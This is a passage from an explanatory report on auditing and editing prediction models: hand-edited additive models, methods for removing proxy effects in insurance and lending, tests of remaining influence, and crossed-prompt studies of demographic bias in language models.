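The S-shaped curve did not fit the distance to the river, so the researchers drew a step by hand. They reasoned that a riverbank leaves the ground unsupported on one side, and that this matters only close to the river.

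They also tried measuring each difference relative to the cell's original value, with a threshold of 600%. Suppose a pair term ranges from −1 to +1, and the rebuilt version changes one cell from −0.7 to +0.9 and another from 0.05 to 0.40. The first change is 80% of the range but only 229% of the original value, so the relative rule wouldn't replace that cell. It would replace the second cell, which changes by 700% of its original value but only 17.5% of the range. On the real model, each rule replaced about 12% of the cells in the term for groundwater and shaking, but the relative rule mostly changed cells that were already near zero and missed the suspicious region.

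| Result on the test sites | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Sites wrongly predicted to spread | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Sites wrongly predicted not to spread | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. Of these new errors, 78 were false alarms at sites that had not spread.

One weakness of the method is that a sum of two single-input curves contains no interaction, so purification would move such a term entirely into the main effects. The edited model therefore counts the two main effects twice in the replaced cells, which probably helps explain why the term for river distance and shaking became the most important one. Where replaced cells border original ones, the edited term can also contain new interactions that come only from the 40% rule.

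The published steps do not include centring the edited terms again, so some of the extra false alarms may come from a higher average score, which changing the constant would correct. A higher average score cannot explain the lower AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the sites.

At one site, 90 metres from the river with strong shaking, the original model's term for that pair of inputs added −3.7 to the log-odds of spreading, while the edited term added +3.2. The site had not spread, so the original model was right and the edited one wrong. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original was right for the wrong physical reason and that the edited model's logic is more trustworthy. They may be right, but they tested both models only on sites from the same earthquake, and neither model had data on soil type.

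### A clinical team that removed every pair term

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a review in which doctors examined a whole model and removed the terms they did not trust. The model predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will need to return or will die within three days. The researchers trained it on data from 15,589 stays at University Hospital Münster in Germany. They limited it to 80 curves and five pair terms so that people could read all of it.

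Before reviewing the model's 85 terms, two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed to count a term as a problem if it reproduced a disparity in health care, reflected an artefact in the data, contradicted medical knowledge, or was impossible to interpret. The review took four hours, about three minutes per term. The team found problems in 33 terms and removed 18 of them.

Five of the removed curves came from a blood-clotting test. Histograms showed that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting since 2019, so curves based on the older values no longer applied.

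The team also removed all five pair terms, even though these were the most important terms in the model. One combined age with the variation in a measure of blood acidity over three days. The doctors could read its heat map, but they do not normally consider such combinations and could not tell what this one meant for a patient.

A program that selects terms by how well they predict can do the opposite. In *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, an automatic method reduced a model of how fast the nerve disease ALS progresses from 379 terms to 19, with little change in error. It kept all ten pair terms but only nine of the 369 curves. Such a method has no information about harm, so it would also keep a harmful term that predicts well.

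| Münster model | AUC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves and 5 pair terms | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| 80 curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| 67 curves left after the review | 0.680 | 0.119 |

The measure in the last column gives more weight to how well the model finds the few patients who return, and higher is better. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that the reviewed model generalises better, because it scored higher than the full model with pair terms. But leaving out the pair terms was enough to raise the AUC to 0.68, and also removing 13 curves brought no further gain. The results varied by about 0.025 between training periods, so even the larger differences are uncertain.

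The reviewers found it hard to decide which terms to remove, because most had at least a minor problem. They noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they trusted the algorithm more when they understood a curve less. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would have made different choices. They also tested the approach on data from a US hospital but retrained the model there, so the result does not show whether the edited curves would work elsewhere.

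### Language models as reviewers

Reviews like this take up doctors' time, so researchers have tried using language models for a first reading. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia model as lists of ranges and scores. Because the full model was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, they had it summarise one curve at a time and then rank the surprises from all the summaries. They used only single-input curves, so this review could not find a suspicious pair term.

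Some of GPT-4's output was useful. It identified a drop in predicted risk at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and suggested that these patients might receive more aggressive care. The doctors in the 1990s had explained the asthma effect in much the same way, and Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's explanation may have come from published papers on the pneumonia data. Its comments on the curves include possible causes and recommendations for further investigation, but no new scores.

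GPT-4 also made mistakes. It flagged the drop in risk with rising blood pressure as surprising, although low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients. When the researchers asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it converted the age score of 0.29 directly into a probability of 57.2%. Lengerich and colleagues count this answer as correct, but it leaves out the model's constant. About 11% of the patients died, and adding 0.29 to the corresponding log-odds gives a risk of only about 14%. The older GPT-3.5 did worse, listing and explaining five surprising effects without having seen any model.

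Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each, so that a reviewer could be judged against known faults. One copy predicted too low a risk for patients who met two or three conditions together, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an artificial jump in one input's effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It was not told which ones had flaws, and it could only run them on inputs of its choice.

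GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 24 runs where the flaw was a joint effect. It listed the flaw first in 68 of those 69 runs. But the instructions had named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script written to search for them found every flaw. The test does not show how well a language model would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described to it.

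It also reported many problems that were minor or did not exist. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of all 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. Even for models without a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. An editor who repaired everything on such a list would make many unnecessary changes.

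Liu and Yang's design would suit a test of repairs, although they did not run one. Each model has a clean version whose output a perfect repair should restore, so one could measure how close an edited model's output comes to it.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot validate an edit

When experts edit a real model, no clean version exists. The usual substitute is a set of held-out records, which tend to share the flaw. If a share $r$ of a group of patients die and the model predicts a probability $p$ for each of them, the expected squared error is

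$$r(1-r) + (p-r)^2$$

The error is smallest when the prediction $p$ equals $r$, the actual death rate in the data. Removing a real but harmful pattern moves the prediction away from that rate, so the error on held-out data rises even if the edit is right.

Suppose 8% of a group die with early hospital treatment, and 20% would die without it. The table gives the expected squared error of three predictions.

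| Predicted risk | Held-out patients, treated early | Patients without early treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (original) | 0.074 | 0.174 |
| 20% (correct edit) | 0.088 | 0.160 |
| 40% (excessive edit) | 0.176 | 0.200 |

On the held-out patients, both edits look worse than the original model. The figures in the last column would show which edit is right, but the hospital does not have them. Held-out data can expose chance patterns in the training sample, because new records do not share them. It can also reveal mistakes, such as deleting the wrong curve. The GAM Changer team uses accuracy mainly for this purpose and calls it "a secondary metric".

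Better evidence has to come from a source without the flaw. Knowledge of the subject qualifies if it does not rest on the same data, as soil mechanics does not rest on the data from the Christchurch sites. Such knowledge usually gives the direction of an effect but not its size. The physician knew from medicine that very low blood pressure should not reduce the predicted risk of sepsis, but the score of 0.38 did not come from that knowledge.

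Data from another setting can help to determine the size. For the Christchurch model, this could mean testing it on another earthquake or adding soil type to the inputs. In Münster, the new clotting test may have created such data by accident, because the researchers had kept the most recent records for testing the model. Comparing the model with and without the five clotting curves might have shown whether removing them was right, but the published results combine their removal with the removal of other terms.

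The most direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns hospital wards to use either the original or the edited model and compares patient outcomes. For small edits, the trial would have to be huge. The age edit to the pneumonia model changed two classifications in a sample of 5,000, so it would change only about 40 among 100,000 similar patients. An effect on so few patients would hardly show in the overall death rate, so researchers would have to look specifically at the cases where the two models disagree.

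No published study appears to have measured outcomes after people began using a hand-edited model. The GAM Changer team planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there, but their 2022 paper reports no results. Hegselmann and colleagues measured only predictive accuracy and collected the reviewers' comments. The closest thing to evidence from practice is a remark by one of the seven data scientists, who said that forcing curves to rise or fall steadily and removing small bumps had made their models more accurate in deployment.

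## How is an effect removed when the model has no term to delete?

An additive model has a separate term for the asthma effect, so an editor can delete that term. In a neural network or a random forest, an input's effect is spread over thousands of weights or splits. To remove it, the developers have to change the training data, the training procedure, the trained model or the way they compute its output. Retraining without the input, the most obvious of these changes, often fails.

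### Leaving the input out

Suppose the true risk is $2g + x$, where $g$ is an input the model should not use and $x$ is a legitimate one. In the data, $g$ rises by 0.5 on average for each unit increase in $x$. A linear model trained on both inputs learns the correct weights, 2 for $g$ and 1 for $x$.

If the developer deletes $g$ and retrains, only $x$ is left to explain the risk. An extra unit of $x$ adds 1 to the risk directly. It also comes with half a unit more of $g$, which adds another 1. If $g$ averages zero when $x$ is zero, the average risk at each value of $x$ is

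$$E[\text{risk} \mid x] = x + 2\,E[g \mid x] = x + 2(0.5x) = 2x$$

The new model therefore gives $x$ a weight of 2, half of which is there because $x$ acts as a proxy for $g$. If the developer instead trains on both inputs and then removes the contribution of $g$, the weight of $x$ stays at 1.

Caruana's advice to keep the asthma column during training follows the same logic. In the slides of a later talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he extends this advice to any potentially offending input. He says developers should "let model become as biased as it can be" and edit it after seeing what it learned.

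The wrong model has better test accuracy here. If $g$ has a variance of 1 and $x$ a variance of 2, the model with the proxy has a mean squared error of 2, compared with 4 for the model that keeps the weight of $x$ at 1. The proxy improves prediction as long as $g$ and $x$ stay correlated. If they were unrelated, the two methods would produce the same model.

### Averaging over the unwanted input

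A black-box model has no weight for $g$ that one could set to zero, but its users can get the same result by running it several times. They train the model with $g$, run it on each case with every possible value of $g$, and average the outputs, weighting each value by its share of the population:

$$h(x) = \sum_g P(g)\,F(x, g)$$

In the example, this gives $x$ plus twice the average of $g$, so $x$ keeps its weight of 1. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a method of this kind for models that set prices or decide eligibility. They wanted to remove proxy effects with less loss of accuracy than banning contentious inputs such as postcodes and credit scores would cause.

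Lindholm, Richman and colleagues worked out the method in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022) for insurers, who cannot legally set prices by sex in the EU. They illustrate it with an invented health insurance portfolio. The table shows claims divided by exposure, the amount of insurance in force.

| | Women | Men | Sex ignored | Averaged over sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32/133 = 0.241 | 4/24 = 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
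| Non-smokers | 28/131 = 0.214 | 48/301 = 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Women make up 85% of the smokers but only 30% of the non-smokers, and they claim more often than men. An insurer that ignores sex therefore charges smokers partly for being mostly women. Its price weights the two sexes by $P(g \mid x)$, their shares among people with the same smoking habits. The averaging formula instead uses $P(g)$, their shares among everyone, so women get a weight of 45% for both smokers and non-smokers. This reduces the difference between smokers and non-smokers from 0.053 to 0.016, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking came from sex.

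Lindholm and colleagues note that this is the formula for partial dependence. Here the insurer averages over one input and keeps all the others, instead of keeping one and averaging over the others.

Averaging over sex does not remove the interaction between sex and smoking from the claim rates. Smoking raises the claim rate by 0.027 for women and by 0.007 for men, so no surcharge that is the same for both sexes can match both figures. The averaged price charges all smokers 0.016 more, which for men is more than twice the surcharge their figures support.

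### What averaging requires

The insurer needs to know each policyholder's sex to train the model, but it can quote a price to a new customer without asking. Data on sex may be easy to get, but many insurers have no records of ethnicity, and customers may not want to disclose it. In the *Iowa Law Review*, Prince and Schwarcz include mandatory collection of such data among the possible remedies for proxy discrimination.

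Lindholm's group later reduced the amount of data needed. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes a neural network that receives only the permitted inputs and outputs one price for each value of the protected attribute, such as one for women and one for men. The network also learns to predict the attribute for people who did not report it, so their records can still be used for training. The insurer then averages the prices as before. On simulated data, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one when every record was complete. When many people's attributes were missing, it was much more accurate than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records.

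The averaged prices may not add up to total claims. In the smoking example, they bring in 110.77 for every 112 of claims. Lindholm and colleagues correct this by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of 44.8%, and raising every price by 1.1% would also work. A model that simply adds the effect of $g$ to the effects of the other inputs has no shortfall, because averaging only moves the mean effect of $g$ into the constant. For a classifier, this holds for log-odds but generally not for probabilities.

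The formula also brings back the problem of impossible combinations. If the education input includes a degree from a women's college, the insurer would need a price for men with that degree. It could drop education from the model, or assume that the difference between men and women is the same for every kind of degree, but no data could test that assumption for a degree that no men have.

Even after the correction with the new weights, women in the example pay more on average than men (0.194 versus 0.187 per unit of exposure) because more of the women smoke. Lindholm and colleagues treat such a gap as separate from proxy discrimination, and their method is not meant to close it.

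### Changing the training data

Caruana and colleagues list three ways the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s could have corrected the asthma effect in their neural network. They could have deleted the asthma column, but inputs such as wheezing would then have acted as proxies. They could also have deleted the asthmatic patients, or kept them and recorded them all as deaths to reflect the intensive care they had received.

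Deleting the patients with asthma prevents the model from using wheezing as a proxy for asthma, because none of the remaining patients have asthma. In the example with $g$ and $x$, a model trained only on records where $g$ is zero gives $x$ its correct weight of 1. Deleting these patients amounts to using the averaging formula with all the weight on "no asthma", so an asthmatic patient gets the same prediction as a similar patient without asthma. This works because "no asthma" is a sensible reference. An insurer would find it hard to justify deleting all women from its data and charging everyone as a man, because neither sex is a sensible reference for the other.

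Caruana and colleagues point out that recording the asthmatic patients as deaths would have mixed up care with death. A network trained on those labels would predict a risk near 100% for every asthmatic patient. A hospital might then admit them, but the output would no longer be a probability of death.

Developers can also add records to the training data. Some fairness-testing programs search for pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute but receive different outputs. Themis, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou presented in 2017, generates random records, changes the attribute in each one and counts how often the output changes. Aequitas, a later program, also starts with a random search, but then makes small changes to the records that revealed a difference, since similar records often reveal more. Its developers used the records it found to retrain the model.

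The effect of the added records depends on their labels. If both members of a pair get the average of the model's two outputs as their label, a model trained on enough such pairs learns $h(x)$ from the averaging formula, with equal weight on each value of the attribute. But mixing the pairs with the original data would pull the model back towards the old pattern. Because these programs change only the protected attribute, they cannot find a proxy. If the model no longer receives the attribute, changing it never affects the output.

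### Constraints and penalties during training

If an expert knows the direction of an effect, the developer can require the model to match it. A monotonicity constraint ensures that the output never falls, or never rises, as a chosen input increases. Programs that train boosted trees can enforce this by rejecting any split that would move the output the wrong way and by limiting the values that later splits in the same branch can take.

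In an additive model, the editor can also enforce the direction after training by applying the isotonic regression from the previous section to a single curve. Caruana shows an age curve from a model trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the people in the data. The noise made patients aged 80 look less risky than those aged 77 or 82, and forcing the curve to rise removes such dips. He adds that unwanted effects of the noise will be worse for minorities, because protecting a small group takes more noise.

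When inputs are correlated, it matters whether a constraint is enforced during or after training. Suppose the developer of the model for $2g + x$ requires that the output not rise with $g$. During training, the best weight for $g$ that satisfies this constraint is 0, and the best weight for $x$ is then 2, which gives the model with the proxy again. Enforcing the constraint after training also sets the weight of $g$ to 0 but leaves the weight of $x$ at 1.

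A penalty is a softer version of a constraint. Ross and colleagues proposed one for neural networks in 2017, which punishes the network during training if its output is sensitive to inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant. For a single unwanted input $g$, the quantity to minimise has the form

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial g}\right)^2$$

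The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best weights are easy to calculate for the linear example with the same variances as before.

| Strength of the penalty, $\lambda$ | Weight of $g$ | Weight of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Very large | 0 | 2 |

The penalty shifts the model's reliance from $g$ to its proxy. It works better when the other inputs can explain the outcome by themselves. For example, an image classifier that relies on a mark in the corner of each picture can learn the shape of the object instead, once the penalty outweighs the benefit of using the mark.

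### Replacing the part of a program that acts as a proxy

None of these methods identifies which part of the model acts as a proxy. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, search for that part and repair it. They treat the trained model as a program and look for an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and affects the output. They score both the association and the effect from 0 to 1, and the user chooses a threshold for each.

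Their example is a shop that advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy. To hide this, the shop could also send the adverts to customers who are not pregnant and will probably never see them. Pregnancy would then no longer be associated with who is sent an advert, so comparing the outputs would find nothing. But the program would still predict pregnancy and use the prediction, which inspecting its intermediate results can reveal.

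The search has to consider combinations of inputs because weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose $x_1 = g + e$ and $x_2 = g - e$, where $e$ is random noise with nine times the variance of $g$. Each input has a correlation of only 0.32 with $g$, so a developer who checked them one at a time might keep both. But a model that adds them computes $2g$ exactly. Datta and colleagues therefore examine sets of terms added together in linear models, and parts of trees and sets of trees in random forests. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, applies a similar definition to linear regression.

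The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the program into its intermediate results.
2. Report each one whose association and influence both exceed the thresholds.
3. Ask a person whether the use is acceptable. A lender might be allowed to use income, for instance, even if it is associated with health.
4. If it is not acceptable, replace an expression in or near the offending part. Of the replacements that bring either score below its threshold, choose the one that costs the least accuracy.

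Datta and colleagues prove that the repaired program no longer contains the targeted proxy use. In tests on real data, their method found more proxy uses than deleting every input associated with the protected attribute would remove. The accuracy lost in a repair grew gradually with the proxy's influence. They tested decision trees, random forests and linear models, whose intermediate results are fairly easy to list.

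The repair requires access to the program itself, and it can remove too much. In the model trained without $g$, the proxy is the expression $2x$, and replacing it with a constant would also remove the legitimate effect of $x$.

### Subtracting an estimated interaction

The undesired effect may be a joint effect of two inputs that are both acceptable separately. A black-box model has no pair term to delete, but an analyst can estimate one and subtract it from the output. Ko (2025), in *STRIDE*, does this as follows:

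1. Run the model on a set of records.
2. Build a family of flexible functions for each input, and another for each of the pairs that seem most likely to interact.
3. Remove the main effects from the pair functions, as purification does for an additive model.
4. Fit the sum of all the functions to the model's outputs in a single least-squares calculation.
5. Subtract the fitted function of the chosen pair from the prediction.

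Ko removed the most influential pairwise interaction from a random forest trained on California house prices. The $R^2$ on test data, the share of the variation in prices that the predictions explain, fell by 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over ten runs. Ko concludes that the interaction was essential to the model. The method is therefore useful for diagnosis, but, as with edits by hand, a loss of test accuracy does not show whether the interaction should stay.

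Subtracting the fitted pair function may not remove the whole interaction. The fitted functions reproduced 93% of the variation in the forest's outputs, so part of the interaction could lie in the remaining 7%. The pair function is also centred like a purified term, so part of the joint effect can remain in the main effects, as in the four-cell loan model.

### Testing whether the influence is gone

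After any of these repairs, the developer needs to check whether the input still affects the output. Changing only that input is not a sufficient test. In *CAFÉ*, Mazhar and Galhotra give the example of a lender whose model uses both an applicant's exact location and the length of their commute. The lender removes location from the model, so editing the location in a record no longer has any effect. But when an applicant moves house, their commute changes, and so does their predicted risk.

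CAFÉ is a test that lets such changes spread to the other inputs. The user has to declare which inputs depend on the removed one, and the test then works as follows:

1. Use existing data to fit a formula for each dependent input, such as one that predicts commute from location.
2. Take a record and set the removed input to one of two values. For a numerical input, these are usually its 10th and 90th percentiles.
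3. Recalculate the dependent inputs, keeping the record's own deviation from the formula. If an applicant's commute is 3 km longer than the formula predicts, it stays 3 km longer than predicted at the new location.
4. Do the same with the second value, and run the model on both versions of the record.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two outputs and average it over many records.

In symbols, if $x_i^{(0)}$ and $x_i^{(1)}$ are the two versions of record $i$, the remaining influence is

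$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|F\big(x_i^{(1)}\big) - F\big(x_i^{(0)}\big)\right|$$

Taking the absolute value prevents opposite effects in different records from cancelling out. The test needs only the model's predictions, so an outside auditor could run it.

Mazhar and Galhotra compared CAFÉ with other checks on data from two simulated systems, Insurance and ALARM, whose true dependencies are known. For each system, they used four methods of removing an input to produce 60 models, and the input still had some influence in all of them. Fifteen of these were retrained without the input's column. They also trained 15 clean models, without the input or anything that depends on it. The table shows how many models each check flagged, with Insurance first and ALARM second.

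| Check | Retrained without the column | All 60 models | Clean models (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing only the removed input | 0%, 0% | 75%, 75% | 0%, 0% |
| Comparing groups' rates of positive predictions | 27%, 0% | 18%, 0% | 40%, 0% |
| Guessing the input's value from the output | 13%, 7% | 27%, 12% | 33%, 13% |
| CAFÉ | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

Retraining left 84% of the input's influence in one system and 93% in the other, all of it through dependent inputs. The first check measures only the direct effect, so every retrained model passed.

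CAFÉ's perfect score is partly due to the design. CAFÉ counts any difference above zero as a failure, and a clean model receives none of the inputs that CAFÉ varies, so its output cannot change. Ranking all the inputs by their remaining influence was harder. CAFÉ ordered 92–93% of pairs correctly, compared with at most 71% for the other methods.

Mazhar and Galhotra trained a model to predict income from real census data, then retrained it without the column for sex. CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained. Most people's sex could still be inferred from another column, which recorded whether they were a husband or a wife. For education, an estimated 32% of the influence remained, and deleting occupation as well only reduced this to 27%. The true figures are unknown, and the estimates depend on an assumed order in which the inputs affect each other.

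A single average can also hide a problem. In one simulated case, two dependent inputs carried effects of +0.53 and −0.50, which almost cancelled within each record. In another, the average influence was 0.076, but it was 0.39 for a group making up 10% of the population. CAFÉ can measure each route and each group separately, but only if the user thinks to check them.

### Why tests of association gave different answers

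The second and third checks in the table test for an association between the removed input and the model's output. The comparison of groups missed small effects because it counts only yes/no decisions. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.7 for one group, the decision stays the same and the check detects no effect. Rare values caused further misses. In the ALARM data, two of the input's three values appeared in only 15 of the 240 test records, too few for a reliable comparison. CAFÉ assigns the values itself, so it does not depend on how often they occur.

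The false alarms came from shared causes. In the Insurance data, other inputs affected both the removed input and the outcome, so a clean model that used those inputs made different predictions for different groups, even though the removed input did not influence its predictions. Mazhar and Galhotra found the same problem with a neural network that reads chest X-rays. In one version of the data, the hospital had no influence on the predictions but shared a cause with the scanner's style. The rates of positive predictions still differed by 0.139 between hospitals, but CAFÉ correctly reported zero.

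These answers depend on the user declaring the right dependencies. When Mazhar and Galhotra added one false dependency, CAFÉ wrongly flagged 93% of the clean models in the Insurance data and 80% in ALARM. If a user leaves out a real dependency, CAFÉ cannot test that route. In their experiments, such an omission never made CAFÉ miss a faulty model, because other routes carried enough influence to reveal the fault.

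CAFÉ also defines removal more strictly than the averaging formula does, as the example of $2g + x$ shows. The table gives the change in output when $g$ rises by 1 in two cases. In the first, raising $g$ by 1 causes $x$ to rise by 1. In the second, $g$ and $x$ are correlated only because they share a cause, so changing $g$ doesn't change $x$.

| Model | Only $g$ changes | $g$ affects $x$ | Shared cause only |
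|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $2g + x$ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Retrained without $g$, $2x$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Averaged over $g$, $x$ plus a constant | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If $g$ affects $x$, CAFÉ flags the averaged model too, because it counts every route from $g$ to the output as prohibited. Lindholm and colleagues would accept this model, since $x$ contributes only its own effect. The right choice depends on the policy. A lender that has promised not to use location may have to give up commute distance as well. An insurer may be allowed to charge smokers more even if women smoke more.

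The last column shows that the retrained model passes CAFÉ, although half of the model's weight on $x$ stands in for $g$. A test of association would not distinguish it from the other repaired model either, because the outputs of both have the same correlation with $g$, about 0.71. To find this kind of proxy, the developer has to train a model that includes $g$ and compare the effect of $x$ in that model with its effect in the retrained one.

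## How are combinations of attributes varied in the text given to a language model?

A language model's input is a text, called a prompt, rather than a table with columns for attributes such as age or race. Its output is a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To probe the model, an analyst varies an attribute in the prompt, keeps the rest of the text the same and compares the outputs. The attribute can be explicit, as in "a 70-year-old woman", or implied, for instance by a first name. Main effects and interactions work as they do for tabular data, but keeping everything else fixed is harder.

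### Crossing attributes in a short prompt

Suppose an analyst wants to test a model that advises landlords, and writes this prompt:

*The applicant is a [30/70]-year-old [man/woman] who works as a nurse. [He/She] has always paid rent on time but owns a dog. Should the landlord accept the application? Answer yes or no.*

A full crossing uses every combination of the attributes' values, which here means four prompts. For each prompt, the analyst calculates the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next token. The table shows invented results, with the probability of "yes" in brackets.

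| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 1.0 (0.73) | 1.6 (0.83) |
| Aged 70 | 1.0 (0.73) | 0.4 (0.60) |

A regression with an interaction term describes the four outputs. Let $W$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let $A$ be 1 for age 70 and 0 for age 30:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_W W + b_A A + b_{WA} W A$$

The coefficients are $b_0 = 1.0$, $b_W = 0.6$, $b_A = 0$ and $b_{WA} = -1.2$. The last one is the interaction contrast, 0.4 − 1.6 − 1.0 + 1.0. Being a woman therefore adds 0.6 at age 30 and subtracts 0.6 at age 70.

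The model penalises only older women, but a regression without the interaction term doesn't show this. It gives gender an effect of zero, because men and women both average 1.0, and age an effect of −0.6, which is half the actual penalty for older women. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the model treats men and women alike and penalises everyone for being old.

As with the loan model, this is only one way to divide up the four outputs. If the analyst codes the attributes as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the gender coefficient reflects the average effect of gender across both ages, which is zero.

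Four outputs determine four coefficients exactly, so one scenario cannot show how reliable the coefficients are. Researchers therefore repeat the crossing in many scenarios and give each scenario its own constant. Each added two-valued attribute doubles the number of prompts. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crosses five two-valued features of a prompt, including whether the system instruction is to be truthful or to appease the user, so it needs 32 versions of every question.

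If the model's answer is free text, the analyst has to measure some feature of it. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) crossed two ages, two genders and two nationalities in 30 requests for career advice and counted hedging words such as "might" per 100 words of each answer. Neither GPT-4 nor LLaMA-3.1-70B refused any request, but GPT-4 hedged more with younger men. They collected only one answer per prompt and identity, so part of this difference may be chance variation between answers.

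### The 9,450 decision prompts

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, built a much larger crossing at the AI company Anthropic. They proceeded as follows:

1. A language model proposed 96 kinds of yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa.
2. The same method produced a template for each decision, with placeholders for age, race and gender. "Yes" was supposed to be the better outcome for the person.
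3. The researchers read the templates and kept 70.
4. They filled each one with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five races, which gave 70 × 9 × 3 × 5 = 9,450 prompts.
5. They recorded the log-odds of "yes" from Anthropic's model Claude 2.0 and fitted a regression, with a white man aged 60 as the reference.

Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely for people over 60. Race and gender had smaller effects when names implied them.

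The prompts covered all 15 combinations of race and gender, but the regression had no terms for those combinations, so it could not have detected an effect like the one on older women in the rental example. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a limitation. They did let the effect of each attribute vary between scenarios. They also rewrote the prompts in several styles and found an interaction between the attributes and the style of the surrounding text. Emotional language increased the bias, and a formal list of facts reduced it.

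### When the rest of the text changes too

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, checked whether the prompts in this data set differed only in the chosen attributes. They sorted the 9,450 prompts into 1,890 groups of five that shared a scenario, age and gender and were meant to differ only by race. They then deleted the word for race, corrected "a" and "an", and compared the remaining text. The five texts were not identical in 1,729 groups (91.5%). When they repeated the check for age, they found differences in 98.5% of the groups.

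The differences arose because a language model had written out the filled prompts and reworded some of them. In a scenario about joining the army, the prompts describe 60-year-old recruits as "young", "older" or "elderly", depending on their race and gender. Pronouns change partway through in about 25% of the prompts about women and 22% of those about men, but in only 0.3% of those about non-binary people. One prompt about a Native American woman contains five typos that are not in the version about a white man.

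Some of these differences correlate with the attribute, so they matter more than random differences, which would tend to average out over many scenarios. If the model that wrote the prompts described one group more favourably, the model under test might answer "yes" more often for that group even if it ignored race and gender. The measured effect therefore mixes the biases of the two models.

With a strict template, a person writes one fixed text per scenario, and an ordinary program inserts the race and gender along with the matching pronouns and verb forms, so every other word stays the same. Reviewers also need to check only 70 texts instead of 9,450. Christian and Mazor estimate that checking the 70 takes one researcher less than two hours.

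Using a template does not fix a badly chosen scenario. Christian and Mazor removed five scenarios, including two in which "yes" harms the person because the question is whether to block their calls or suspend their account. If a model favoured a group equally in all 70 scenarios, the reversed effect in those two would make the average look about 6% smaller. Christian and Mazor also dropped age entirely because some combinations made no sense, such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher. Changing one attribute in tabular data can cause the same problem.

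In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) used Tamkin's scenarios to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. Their list of scenarios still includes the two reversed ones. They crossed three ages, two genders and six backgrounds. Both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans when the prompt stated these attributes.

Christian and Mazor made their own set of 520 prompts by crossing 65 scenarios with two genders and four races. They used it mainly for experiments on blinding a model to race and gender, which the next section covers. Stating both attributes changed the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, compared with a version that mentioned neither. These are averages of absolute changes, so a change that helps a group in one scenario does not cancel one that hurts it in another. A regression also found that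 part of the change was consistent across scenarios, with both models favouring Black applicants, as Claude 2.0 had.

Careless wording is therefore probably not the only cause of the earlier result on race, though Christian and Mazor did not retest Claude 2.0. Their regression had three terms for race and a separate one for gender, so it did not test for joint effects of race and gender either.

### The choice of cue

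A clean template still requires the analyst to decide how to signal the attribute. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether this choice matters. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for medical, salary or legal advice, and the right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race in four ways:

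- an explicit note that the user is, for example, a Black man
- a note that gives the user's first name
- a translation of the question into African American English
- an earlier conversation between a model and a person from the group

A cue's effect on a prompt is how much the answer changes compared with the same prompt without a cue. Across prompts, the effects of two different cues for the same group had an average correlation of only 0.66, while the effects of the same type of cue for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98. The form of the cue thus affected the answers more than the group it stood for.

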